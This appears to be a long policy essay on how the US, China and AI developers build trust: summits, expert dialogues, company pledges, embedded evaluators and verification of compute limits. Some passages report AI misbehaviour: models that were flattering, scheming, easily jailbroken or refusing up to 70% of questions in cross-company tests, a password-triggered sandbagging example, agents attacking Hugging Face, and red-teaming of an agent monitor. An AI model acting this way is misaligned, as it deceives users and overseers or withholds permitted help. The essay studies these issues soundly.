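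The Singapore Consensus, published in May 2025, sets priorities for research instead of summarising results. Scientists from the United States, China and other countries agreed on what the field should study, from methods of assessing risk to ways of keeping control of a system after its release. Nobody has to carry out or pay for the research it recommends. Like the safety report, it has technical content but takes the form of a declaration.

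The UN's own scientific panel, with 40 researchers from different regions, released its first assessment in July 2026. In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, Finlay (2026) argues that the panel and the other scientific efforts should work together more closely, since they have mostly proceeded separately. Wider membership could make their findings harder for any one government to dismiss, but it also gives governments more opportunities to put pressure on the authors, a danger Bucknall and colleagues see in all reports of this kind.

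### Talks between experts

The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together prominent scientists from China and the West, including the Turing Award winners Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao. The group first met in Britain in 2023, then in Beijing and Venice in 2024. In Beijing it proposed red lines, such as a ban on developing AI that can copy or improve itself without human approval.

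In Venice they turned to how to enforce such lines. They wanted developers to show their own governments that a system would not cross a red line, and an international body to bring the national authorities together and eventually audit their rules. They also called for independent funds for safety and verification research, which should grow to a third of spending on AI research and development. Gardels, in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, calls this the group's most substantive consensus to that point, but Gardels co-founded the institute that hosted the meeting, so the praise is not entirely impartial. The network of AI safety institutes is perhaps the closest equivalent to the proposed international body, but it does no auditing and China is not a member.

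Scientists can agree on such demanding measures partly because they do not have to pay for them or persuade a parliament. Guest, Aird and Heide (2023), in *International AI safety dialogues*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, considers how dialogues of this sort could still reduce risk. The authors looked at similar events in the past and at research on track 2 diplomacy, and also used their own experience. Their advice to organisers includes the following:

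- Treat the meeting as a joint attempt to find out what is true, and keep negotiation out of it.
- Keep confidential who said what, and perhaps publish only some of the participants' names.
- Invite people from other countries too, so that the meeting looks less like a contest between the United States and China.
- Meet in a fairly neutral place, such as Singapore or Switzerland, and prepare a glossary of technical terms.
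- Consider publishing a summary, so that each country knows experts in the other share its concerns.

The summary addresses the problem in Jervis's stag hunt by giving developers in each country some reason to expect the others to take burdensome precautions too. This works only if the experts' views indicate what their companies and governments will do. Guest and colleagues expect Chinese participants to have closer links to their government than American participants have to theirs. The Chinese participants may therefore reveal more about official thinking, but they may also be less free to disagree with it.

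The same authors warn that a badly run dialogue could do harm. Participants who hear too much about the power of AI might go home more eager to build it. They might also accidentally reveal how to make models more capable, which could speed up development and spread dangerous knowledge. Their own governments might accuse them of consorting with an adversary or conducting an unauthorised foreign policy, and they would then lose the influence that made them worth inviting. The authors recommend rules against sharing technical details, and suggest that organisers avoid military subjects because these encourage people to think in terms of winning and losing.

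The Brookings-Tsinghua series has departed from this last piece of advice since 2019, because its main subjects are military AI and international security. It has lasted through several years of poor relations between the two governments, and UNIDIR (2026) has highlighted it as an example of good practice in confidence-building. One series can't prove the advice wrong, but it suggests that security specialists can discuss weapons calmly, while a group of computer scientists might find it harder.

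### What rivals could safely work on

Bucknall and colleagues ask which technical projects would be least dangerous for rivals to work on together. They consider the risks that a project might make AI more powerful everywhere, help the weaker side catch up, expose secrets, or give one side a chance to sabotage the other.

| Area | What makes cooperation safer | What could go wrong | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
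| **Verification research** | It checks claims that a party has already made, so it need not reveal new abilities | One side hides a flaw that lets it fake compliance; inspectors learn about equipment | Better suited |
| **Protocols and standards** | They write down what all sides already know | States push for standards that favour their own companies | Better suited |
| **Shared infrastructure** | Some testing software reveals little that is secret | Computing power can serve almost any purpose; shared systems can contain hidden flaws | Harder |
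| **Evaluations** | Tests for false or biased content need no secret knowledge | Ways of drawing out a model's full ability can also improve the model; testers need access to it | Harder |

Verification research would look for ways to confirm facts such as how much computing power a developer had used to train a model. The methods need not improve anyone's models. The authors compare this approach with the Open Skies Treaty, which let states fly over each other's territory in aircraft with certified sensors of an agreed resolution, so each side knew in advance how much the other could see. To prevent sabotage, the authors suggest developing the methods in public and paying people who find flaws.

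Evaluations carry more risk because a good tester tries to find out the most a model can do. Researchers discovered some years ago that models solved many problems better when told to think step by step, and some developers have since built that instruction into their products. A government that shared such a technique in a joint test of hacking ability would give its rival a better hacking tool.

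In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, which prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The designs were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. AI safety techniques are often harder to separate from what makes a model capable. For instance, training a model on people's ratings of its answers makes it safer but also more useful.

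These judgements cover only the risks of cooperating. The authors leave the benefits to later research, so the safest projects may not be the most valuable. Verification methods are also at an early stage. Mathematical techniques for proving that software behaves correctly can't yet deal with large language models, and the authors describe ways of checking computing power as undeveloped. None of the authors lists a Chinese institution as an employer, and Chinese officials might see different dangers. The paper is also not a fully independent endorsement of the scientists' Venice proposals, since Bengio is one of its authors and two others work for the Safe AI Forum, which organises those dialogues.

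The ranking is still awkward for anyone who hopes to extend the existing joint tests to China, because the allied institutes do evaluations more than anything else, and evaluations are among the harder things for rivals to share. Protocols, which consist mainly of agreed texts, are easier to share.

### Is quiet work better?

The case for quiet technical work is strongest if one looks only at what each activity leaves behind.

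| | Declarations | Joint tests | Scientific reports | Expert dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Output** | Principles | Results and better methods | Reviews of evidence; research priorities | Recommendations; personal contacts |
| **Evidence left** | A text and a list of names | Published methods and scores for unnamed models | Findings that readers can check against the research | Usually a statement or essays |
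| **US and Chinese participation** | Both in three of eight texts | US in some; China in none | Both in the 2024 interim report | Individuals from both |
| **After the US change of government in 2025** | One process stopped; the United States left another | The network continued under a new name | Work continued | Work continued |
| **Route to decision-makers** | Ministers and leaders attend | Institutes report to their governments | Governments help to choose experts | Participants' own contacts |

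The joint tests compare well on evidence and survival, but they also had the easiest conditions, because the participants already trusted each other and mostly wanted the same thing. Rivals might gain much less from the same exercise. The United States and China have not tried one, so nobody can say how much less. So far, the two countries have jointly produced almost nothing but texts, in public or in private.

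American and Chinese scientists have cooperated more on AI safety than their governments have. In 2017 China overtook Britain as the largest source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety researchers, and it kept that position in the years Bucknall and colleagues studied. Most American safety papers still had no foreign co-author. This cooperation did not need a summit, but it gives neither government any assurance about the other country's laboratories.

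Technical bodies also had to make concessions to survive. The American institute dropped "safety" from its name under Trump and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the network made a similar change. British ministers now defend the network's work mainly as a way to build trust in AI and increase its use. The new names may have protected the testers from politicians who associated safety with regulation, but they may also mean that the testers will spend less time on dangers that are remote or inconvenient for business.

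Technical work done quietly does not always build confidence. In 2024 the US government set up a consortium of companies and universities to advise on measuring AI safety. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that it grew to about 280 members, but that the agency in charge published no records of its meetings, aims or achievements. The consortium may have done useful work, but outsiders have no more reason to believe that than to believe a declaration, and foreign rivals have even less reason to believe it.

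Even between allies, technical work depends on political permission. Reports emerged in September 2026 that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until it had reviewed them. Britain's institute confirmed that nobody outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. The following month, The Indian Express reported in *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* that the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had said the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He added that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". If Washington can hesitate to give British testers access, it seems very unlikely to let Chinese testers examine an unreleased model soon.

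Britain has responded partly by strengthening ties with other countries. In April, Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reported that it planned to work with France, Germany and Canada on AI security. Under an October agreement, Britain and Canada will hold regular exchanges on evaluation methods and explore swapping staff. They will also send sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of five English-speaking countries, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. This cooperation is deeper than any summit has produced, partly because it uses a channel that China can never join.

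Declarations can help technical staff get permission to cooperate across borders. A tester in a government institute has no authority to invite foreign colleagues or share results with them. The Bletchley and Seoul summits gave ministers an occasion and a deadline for granting that authority. Finlay, whose organisation promotes responsible AI, considers the institute network one of the most tangible products of the summits. The US Political Declaration had also begun to produce working groups before the US government lost interest. The New Delhi text has so far had few visible results, so a summit seems to help only when a government or agency is ready to take up the work afterwards.

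People speak more frankly in private, and technical content gives them something to check. The joint tests had plenty of technical content but little privacy, because the institutes publicized them. The expert dialogues are usually stronger on privacy than on checkable results.

A shared US-Chinese definition of an AI incident would use both technical cooperation and public declarations. It is a protocol, one of the two areas of cooperation that Bucknall and colleagues consider better suited to rivals, and they suggest that a common definition could help different countries' reporting systems work together. Technical staff could draft it in private from cases both sides already know about, such as the intrusions in Australia and at Amap, without either side opening a model to the other. But the drafters would first need instructions from above, and a senior official would have to adopt the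 definition publicly before the officers at each end of the incident channel could rely on it.

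## How do AI developers reassure states and one another?

Officials could agree on what counts as an AI incident without any company's help, but companies hold most of the facts that governments would then have to report. To convince governments and each other that they know what their models do and can control them, developers have published test results, signed pledges and let outsiders examine their models. The forms of outside access differ mainly in who is allowed to examine the models.

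| Measure | Who looks | What they can see | What reaches a foreign rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| **System card** | Anyone | The developer's own account of a model and its tests | The same document |
| **Government testing before release** | Staff of the US or British institute | An unreleased model | Whatever the institute or the company publishes |
| **Frontier Model Forum** | Member companies | What other members choose to share | General technical reports |
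| **Cross-company test** | A competing developer | How released models behave with some filters relaxed | Published findings, and a chance to repeat some tests |
| **Embedded evaluation** | Organisations the developer accepts | Internal models, records and some staff | Public reports, after redactions |

### Documents and tests before release

A developer chooses the tests, runs them and writes the system card that describes them. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined what 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. All 16 had described their models' capabilities, which also helps to sell the models. OpenAI had the best overall record but earned no point for reporting its model's limitations.

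An outside review can make such documents more informative, even when it goes badly for the company. METR, a US nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on AI speeding up AI research. METR (2026) did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. The reviewers objected to the size and framing of a survey on the use of Anthropic's models, and thought its results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. A rival government could learn more from this criticism than from the original report, because a company with much to hide would have good reason to refuse the review.

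Staff at a government institute can learn more than readers of a system card because they can try a model before its release. OpenAI and Anthropic signed memoranda that gave the US AI Safety Institute direct access to their models, and Wang and colleagues gave only these two companies a point for sharing information with government. In June 2026 Donald Trump ordered a voluntary arrangement for examining frontier models before release, according to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

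Britain's institute also depends on the companies' goodwill. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reports that Anthropic declined to let the institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, although the two had worked together before. China has no such access and may find American testing unsettling, because tests of how well a model can hack also show what it could do for American spies, and the American government learns the results before China's does.

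Developers also exchange information privately through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Wang and colleagues credited seven companies with belonging to a forum that shares information about risks, mostly because they are members of this one. Outsiders, including foreign governments, can't read what members tell each other, so membership is evidence only that a company takes part.

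### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its internal safety tests on the other's released models. Both worked through the developer API, and each relaxed some of its safety filters for the other. They published their findings on the same day in August.

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the exercise. In the most labour-intensive test, a version of Anthropic's model Claude invented situations, played the user and tried to draw out harmful behaviour over long conversations. Another Claude model then scored the results, usually without being told which company's model it was judging. OpenAI (2025) concentrated on whether models put a developer's instructions above a user's, resisted attempts to get round their safeguards,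 made up facts, or schemed.

| Tester | Models tested | Better results | Worse results |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini | o3 behaved as well as Anthropic's own models overall, or better | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 gave detailed help with drugs, bombs and planned attacks, often after a simple request |
| **OpenAI** | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 | Both were strong at obeying the developer when a user tried to override its instructions | Both were easier to talk out of their safeguards than o3 and o4-mini, and refused up to 70% of questions in a test for made-up facts |

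Anthropic found no severe misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, but it saw some worrying behaviour in every model. All except o3 tended to flatter users, sometimes to the point of encouraging delusions.

Both companies warned readers against precise comparisons. Anthropic's testers could not see the private reasoning of OpenAI's models. They also used software built for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear tool-use errors in about 6% of conversations. Each company had designed some of its tests around its own models' known faults. OpenAI replayed attacks that people had developed against OpenAI models, and Anthropic's blackmail scenarios started from problems it had seen in Claude. A model tested by another company may therefore look better than it would in tests designed to find its own weaknesses. Two governments that exchanged tests would have the same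 difficulty.

Some findings are easy to believe because they went against the tester's interests. Anthropic competes with OpenAI, so its praise for o3 carries more weight than the same praise from OpenAI would. However, the companies showed each other their results before publication to avoid misunderstandings, which also gave each a chance to ask for gentler wording.

The results were also dated when they were published, because OpenAI had already released GPT-5. Bowman and colleagues expected joint exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing because these exercises take a lot of organising. They thought publishing test materials would reach more developers. OpenAI wanted more standard testing software to make future rounds easier.

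### Promises and scores

In 2023, 15 companies made eight commitments to the Biden White House, the first major set of AI company pledges to a government. Apple joined in 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangers, share information about risks and protect their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft.

Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered each one for all 16 companies, using only what the companies had published. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 answers and agreed on 363 (76%), and the whole group then settled the rest. Two people awarding points at random, at the companies' final average rate, would have agreed on about half. The wording of the commitments evidently left a lot of room for interpretation.

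The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, and Apple came last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten companies.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, for which 11 of the 16 scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average as both 17% and 22.9%, but only 17% can be right. No company earned more than two of the three available points, so even if the other five had all earned two, the average would have been 20.8%.

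The scores can mislead in both directions. Fourteen companies got the top score for marking AI-made sound and images, many of them because they made no models that produce either. A company that protects its model weights well but doesn't disclose how would score zero. The scores also can't show whether the pledges changed anything. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight 45%, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. They also summarise an earlier review in which MIT Technology Review asked the first seven companies what they had done and found progress on testing and watermarks, but less on sharing information.

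In May 2024, 16 companies signed a further set of commitments at the Seoul summit. Each promised to publish a framework stating which risks it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, 12 companies now have such a framework, including Anthropic, which published the first in 2023. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since drawn on these frameworks in writing binding rules. But the Seoul signatories set their own thresholds, and a company can raise one without formally breaking its promise.

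The Beijing developer Zhipu AI signed the Seoul commitments alongside OpenAI and Anthropic. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent, signed separate commitments through the AI Industry Alliance of China, which has close links to the government. Their promises resemble the Western ones and include testing models for dangers and being more open about them. Wang and colleagues' scores do not cover them. In the Amap case, outsiders raised the alarm before Tencent did.

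### A promise to pause, withdrawn

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally promised that the company would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. This was one of the most specific promises any developer had made, since it set out who would do what, and when. But Anthropic itself judged whether a model had reached that level, and it could rewrite the policy.

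Anthropic revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) on February 24, 2026, 29 months after the first version. The new version puts commitments related to competitors in a separate appendix, and the company no longer promises to pause when it lacks a significant lead over them. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive told *TIME* it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic (2026) presented the revision as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. The revision added regular risk reports, with rules for outside reviewers and redactions.

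Critics saw a broken promise. In the LessWrong discussion *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, commented that he would probably feel betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy. Other participants debated how far to trust recollections of what he had thought of it at the time.

Anthropic reasons like the hunter in Jervis's stag hunt who leaves because he expects the others to. This is a respectable reason, but it implies that the old pledge was only as strong as Anthropic's confidence in its competitors, which no outsider could measure. A foreign government that relied on the pledge would have been wrong within three years, without any bad faith on Anthropic's part. Anthropic is more candid in the new version about when it will hold back, but it still decides whether its lead is significant.

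Replacing the old promise to pause with risk reports may even have helped outsiders. The promise would have given them evidence only when Anthropic paused or failed to, while the reports provide evidence every few months, including METR's criticism. But the reports do not commit the company to stopping, and a government worried about a dangerous model may care most about that commitment.

### Evaluators inside the companies

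In September 2026, while the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face was still in the news, Dario Amodei promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic. Sam Altman then promised "employee-like access" at OpenAI.

METR had already tried a less intrusive approach early in the year, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning (METR, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*). After the Hugging Face attack, three outside researchers spent six days in total at OpenAI. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had so much material to read that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than people's. A longer stay would let researchers do more of the analysis themselves.

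Negotiations over secrecy soon complicated the promises. Amodei had said that evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed their editorial independence. Yet as late as October 5 both companies were seeking strict control over publication, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports. The companies faced a real difficulty, because an evaluator may need trade secrets about how a model works to judge its dangers.

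On October 15, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and access to its internal systems (Reuters, *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*). OpenAI followed on November 16, announcing agreements with four organisations. The terms vary a good deal.

| Evaluator and host | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| **METR at Anthropic** (six people) | About the same as Anthropic's own risk assessors, except for customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public |
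| **SecureBio at Anthropic** | Review of the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | Anthropic must approve |
| **Apollo Research at OpenAI** (six people, four months) | Selected models, some unreleased, with training data and records of flagged behaviour | Public reports; Apollo can explain the limits on its work |
| **Transluce at OpenAI** (six weeks) | OpenAI's internal alignment tests; models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved | Findings for the company and the public |

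OpenAI also brought in METR to carry out two assessments and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, to analyse training. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before any substantive conversation. OpenAI answered that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*,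 Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of partners but concluded the terms fell short of Altman's promise. That seems right, since hardly any employees work under such restrictions.

Staff may also tell outside evaluators less if they fear for their jobs. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. Other employees may fear for their jobs whichever account is true.

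Anthropic's arrangements also have a weakness. The first embedded evaluator it named was Faculty, the specialist AI business of consulting firm Accenture, which already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. Anthropic also pays for the work directly. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a company with which they have other significant business, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

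Outside reviewers have nevertheless published some uncomfortable results since September. One employee each from METR and Redwood Research, both safety nonprofits, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. METR says they found several new weaknesses. It also published two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord. Each company promised four layers of protection: controls on its models during training and use, an internal team to check the controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board to oversee everything. The companies also promised to ensure that their models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.

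Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the signatories did not agree on a common auditor or method of testing. Two companies could therefore pass quite different audits. A company that fails to keep its promises faces no penalty, though the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* says it may make sense to turn the steps into law later.

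The accord became more practical on December 3, when officials and the companies set dates. The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by December 31, and to have minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They will only "aim" to have the board committees meet by January 31. Anyone will be able to see whether a company has named an auditor, but it will be much harder to tell whether the auditor saw enough to judge the controls, unless the companies let the auditor discuss limits, a right that METR and Apollo negotiated.

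OpenAI presented its November agreements as support for its commitments under the accord, so the accord may have sped them up. Companies are also under legal pressure. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. A court can order a company to hand over records, which none of the assessors can do.

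### What a foreign government can believe

Findings from METR or Apollo can reassure Beijing only if it trusts them, and it has little reason to. The developers chose the evaluators and set the terms, and no Chinese organisation takes part. The companies are also close to Washington. Their leaders signed the accord beside the president, the US government can test their models first, and Scott Bessent has described their technological lead as a defence against China. So a Chinese official could reasonably suspect that an American company would hide information from outside evaluators if Washington wanted it to.

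Embarrassing findings are the most likely to be believed. In the hospital case, published weaknesses in the company's monitoring would support Washington's claim that the incident was an accident, which could ease Beijing's fears about American intentions. But Beijing would also have reason to expect more accidents and could become more worried about American competence.

American officials also find it hard to trust Chinese companies' assurances. A promise made through an alliance with links to the Chinese government may persuade them that Beijing takes AI safety seriously, but it does little to persuade them that the companies are independent of the government. Few would trust a Chinese auditor's assessment of DeepSeek.

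American and Chinese developers have had little direct contact. Developers from both countries signed the same pledge in Seoul, but the Frontier Model Forum's six members at the end of 2024 were all American, as were all the accord's signatories. The *Financial Times* reported in January 2024 that staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere had met Chinese experts privately in Geneva twice in 2023. The Chinese side included people from Tsinghua University, so the companies were talking more with academics and state-backed institutions than with competitors.

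A cross-test like the one in 2025 would be a modest next step, because it needs only released models and some relaxed filters. Many Chinese developers publish their model weights, so American companies can already test those models without asking. Chinese developers would need permission to test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, since neither company offers its services in China. Both companies would probably worry about distillation. Anthropic's testers held thousands of conversations with OpenAI's models, and a Chinese tester who did the same would have thousands of answers to train on. Distillation usually takes many more than that, so a cap on the number of conversations could limit the risk. The two sides could also have a third party run the tests and pass on only the scores.

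## Can anyone check that a dialogue has lowered risk?

If a third party tested American and Chinese models and passed on only the scores, both governments would learn that the developers had kept a promise to allow tests, but not whether the tests had made a crisis less likely. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction. A state may be able to confirm that its rival trained a model with less than an agreed amount of computing power, but it would need a separate analysis to find out whether the limit deals with the danger that worried them both.

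### What an outsider could observe

How much a rival can see depends on the promise.

| Commitment | What a rival could observe | What would stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Incident channel** | Whether the other office answers drills, and how quickly | Whether leaders would answer in a crisis |
| **Incident notices** | Whether they match the intrusions it detects itself | Incidents that neither side notices |
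| **Shared evaluations** | Whether a rerun gives the same result | Abilities that a model conceals |
| **Human control of weapons** | Written procedures and conduct in exercises | The software in use |
| **Limits on computing** | Data centres, chip purchases and power supply | What the chips compute |

An incident channel is the easiest of these to check, because the government that sends a test message knows when the reply arrived. Drills should come without warning, some of them at night, and present an invented incident that the receiving office has to translate and pass on. Suppose Washington runs 50 drills in a year and Beijing acknowledges 47 within the agreed 15 minutes. That is 94%, and the true rate is probably between 83% and 99%. The drills test duty officers, translators and equipment, but not whether senior officials would refuse calls again, as they did during the balloon affair.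 In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) want the two governments to get into the habit of talking before a crisis, and regular drills would help with that too.

A government can estimate what share of incidents another government reports by comparing the notices it receives with the intrusions it finds itself. Suppose China detects ten intrusions by American AI agents, and American notices covered six of them. The United States then seems to report about 60% of incidents, although with only ten cases the true share could be anywhere from 26% to 88%. If it sent 30 notices in total, there were about 30 ÷ 0.6, or 50, incidents. Biologists estimate fish populations in the same way, by marking some fish and counting how many in the next catch are marked.

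The estimate assumes that the two countries find incidents independently. If American companies mainly report intrusions that they expect the victim to discover anyway, the true total is above 50 and the United States looks more open than it is.

A rival can rerun a shared evaluation only on a model it has access to. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a possible way round this. The nonprofit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic demonstrated that organisations could inspect code together and then run it on data they kept private from each other. This relies on technologies like confidential computing, in which a chip runs the code in a protected area and releases only the result. American testers could in principle question an unreleased Chinese model this way without getting a copy. The developer would not see the questions, so it could not train the model to pass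 them.

Harack thinks companies and government institutes could use the approach at scale today for commercial models. But industry designed confidential computing for business customers, and he warns that relying on current versions might be foolhardy if the United States or China tried hard to break them.

A secure test can still give misleading results if the model's abilities are hidden. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) lists this problem, known as sandbagging, among the open challenges. For instance, a developer could train a model to show a hacking skill only after someone enters a password.

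Human control of weapons is much harder to check. An army could publish its approval procedures and invite foreign officers to an exercise in which a person authorises every strike, but it could change the software after they left. In one of several remedies that Harack and colleagues consider, both sides could watch technicians load an approved model into a drone in encrypted form and record a digital fingerprint of it. If the drone later crashed, inspectors could compare the fingerprint with what they found in the wreckage. Nobody is known to have built the necessary hardware.

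Another remedy is for each weapon to keep a record of its decisions, which the army would open to review after a delay, perhaps of years. This needs no speculative technology, but human reviewers would learn a good deal about the army's operations, and a rival might not want to wait years to find out whether a machine had acted alone. Even if Trump and Xi put the Shenzhen understanding in writing, it would be one of the hardest kinds of AI commitment to verify.

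Harack and colleagues made the following judgements about what states could check in 2025 and after five years of serious effort.

| Agreement | In 2025 | After five years of effort |
|---|---|---|
| **Share knowledge of AI risks** | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
| **Pool resources for a common goal** | Yes | Yes |
| **Detect and respond to emergencies in AI computing** | No | Maybe |
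| **Regulate computing in data centres** | No | Yes |
| **Regulate AI-enabled weapons** | Very limited | Limited |

These are the researchers' estimates, and nobody has tested most of the methods behind them against a determined state. The researchers did try to avoid optimism by assuming, for example, that developers will be able to train large models across many small data centres, which would make cheating easier to hide.

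### Limits on computing power

A developer needs data, algorithms and chips to make a frontier model. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and conceal, while advanced chips are physical objects from a handful of suppliers, so proposals for verified limits usually start with the chips. Baker and colleagues divide the task in two. A state has to show that the computing it declares obeys the rules, and its rival needs to know that there is no undeclared computing, whether in known data centres or hidden ones. They suggest six layers of evidence for projects that use thousands of chips for months:

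1. Security features inside the chips, which can log what the chips do.
2. Devices that intercept the data passing between chips.
3. Sensors that measure physical traces such as power use.
4. Programmes that protect and reward whistleblowers.
5. Interviews with staff.
6. Each state's own intelligence work.

Measuring power use is one example of how the third layer would work. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips that each draw one kilowatt when busy, and a meter shows that they draw ten megawatts around the clock. If the owner's declared projects keep only 8,000 chips busy, about 2,000 are doing undeclared work. The real calculation would be less exact, because different tasks draw different amounts of power.

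The layers that depend on people are the quickest to set up. If whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence each had a 40% chance of exposing a violation, and the chances were independent, at least one would expose it 78% of the time. But a state that gave the forbidden work to a small, loyal team could defeat all three at once. Device-based layers depend less on loyalty, but Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could evade them until engineers make substantial progress.

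Harack and colleagues explain how two rivals might check what chips compute without seeing the data:

1. As the chips work, security hardware turns their data and code into short strings of characters called cryptographic commitments, which go to the inspecting state. The strings don't reveal the data, but the developer can't swap the data later without producing different strings.
2. The developer takes the original data to a neutral data centre that both states have built and guard together.
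3. A program there recomputes the strings to confirm that the data is the same.
4. The program runs the inspecting state's tests, parts of which the developer can't see.
5. Only the results leave the building.

No such data centre exists, and the researchers aren't certain that anyone can build one. They estimate that a crash programme could cover a few important data centres in about a year, and that a more robust system would take one to three years of intense work. New security features inside chips would take longer, because manufacturers would have to design them and the new chips would then have to replace the old ones. A suspicious state also can't examine the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it.

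Even a good verification system may have gaps. Harack and colleagues ask how worried a state should be if perfect checks covered 80% of its rival's chips. That depends on what the rival could do with the other 20%. If training a dangerous model took 10% of the country's chips, the rival could train it using only unchecked chips.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) are hopeful about verification even though the technology is immature, because more access, such as physical inspections of data centres, can often make up for it. But access may be the most difficult thing for a military rival to grant.

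### When inspection reveals too much

An inspector who enters a data centre to count chips may also see how the building gets its power and which projects belong to the army. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the fear of revealing such information has prevented more agreements than the fear of secret cheating. A state can remove the fear of cheating by letting its rival look wherever it likes, so the question is why states seldom allow this.

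In their model, monitoring must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. These two conditions can conflict. A simplified example with invented numbers illustrates the first. Suppose a state gains 3 from cheating if nobody notices and loses 2 if its rival finds out. If *q* is the probability that the rival finds out, the expected gain from cheating is 3(1 − *q*) − 2*q*, or 3 − 5*q*. This falls to zero when *q* reaches 0.6, so the rival needs monitoring that catches at least 60% of violations.

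Now suppose that inspections thorough enough to catch more than 40% would also show the rival how to cripple the state's data centres in a war. The state will allow no more than 40%, so no agreement is possible, even though both sides would be better off with one. If the rival could catch 60% with its own satellites and spies, it would not need inspectors. If inspections revealed only violations, a deal would always be possible in the model, however tempting it was to cheat, because the state could safely allow inspections as thorough as its rival needed.

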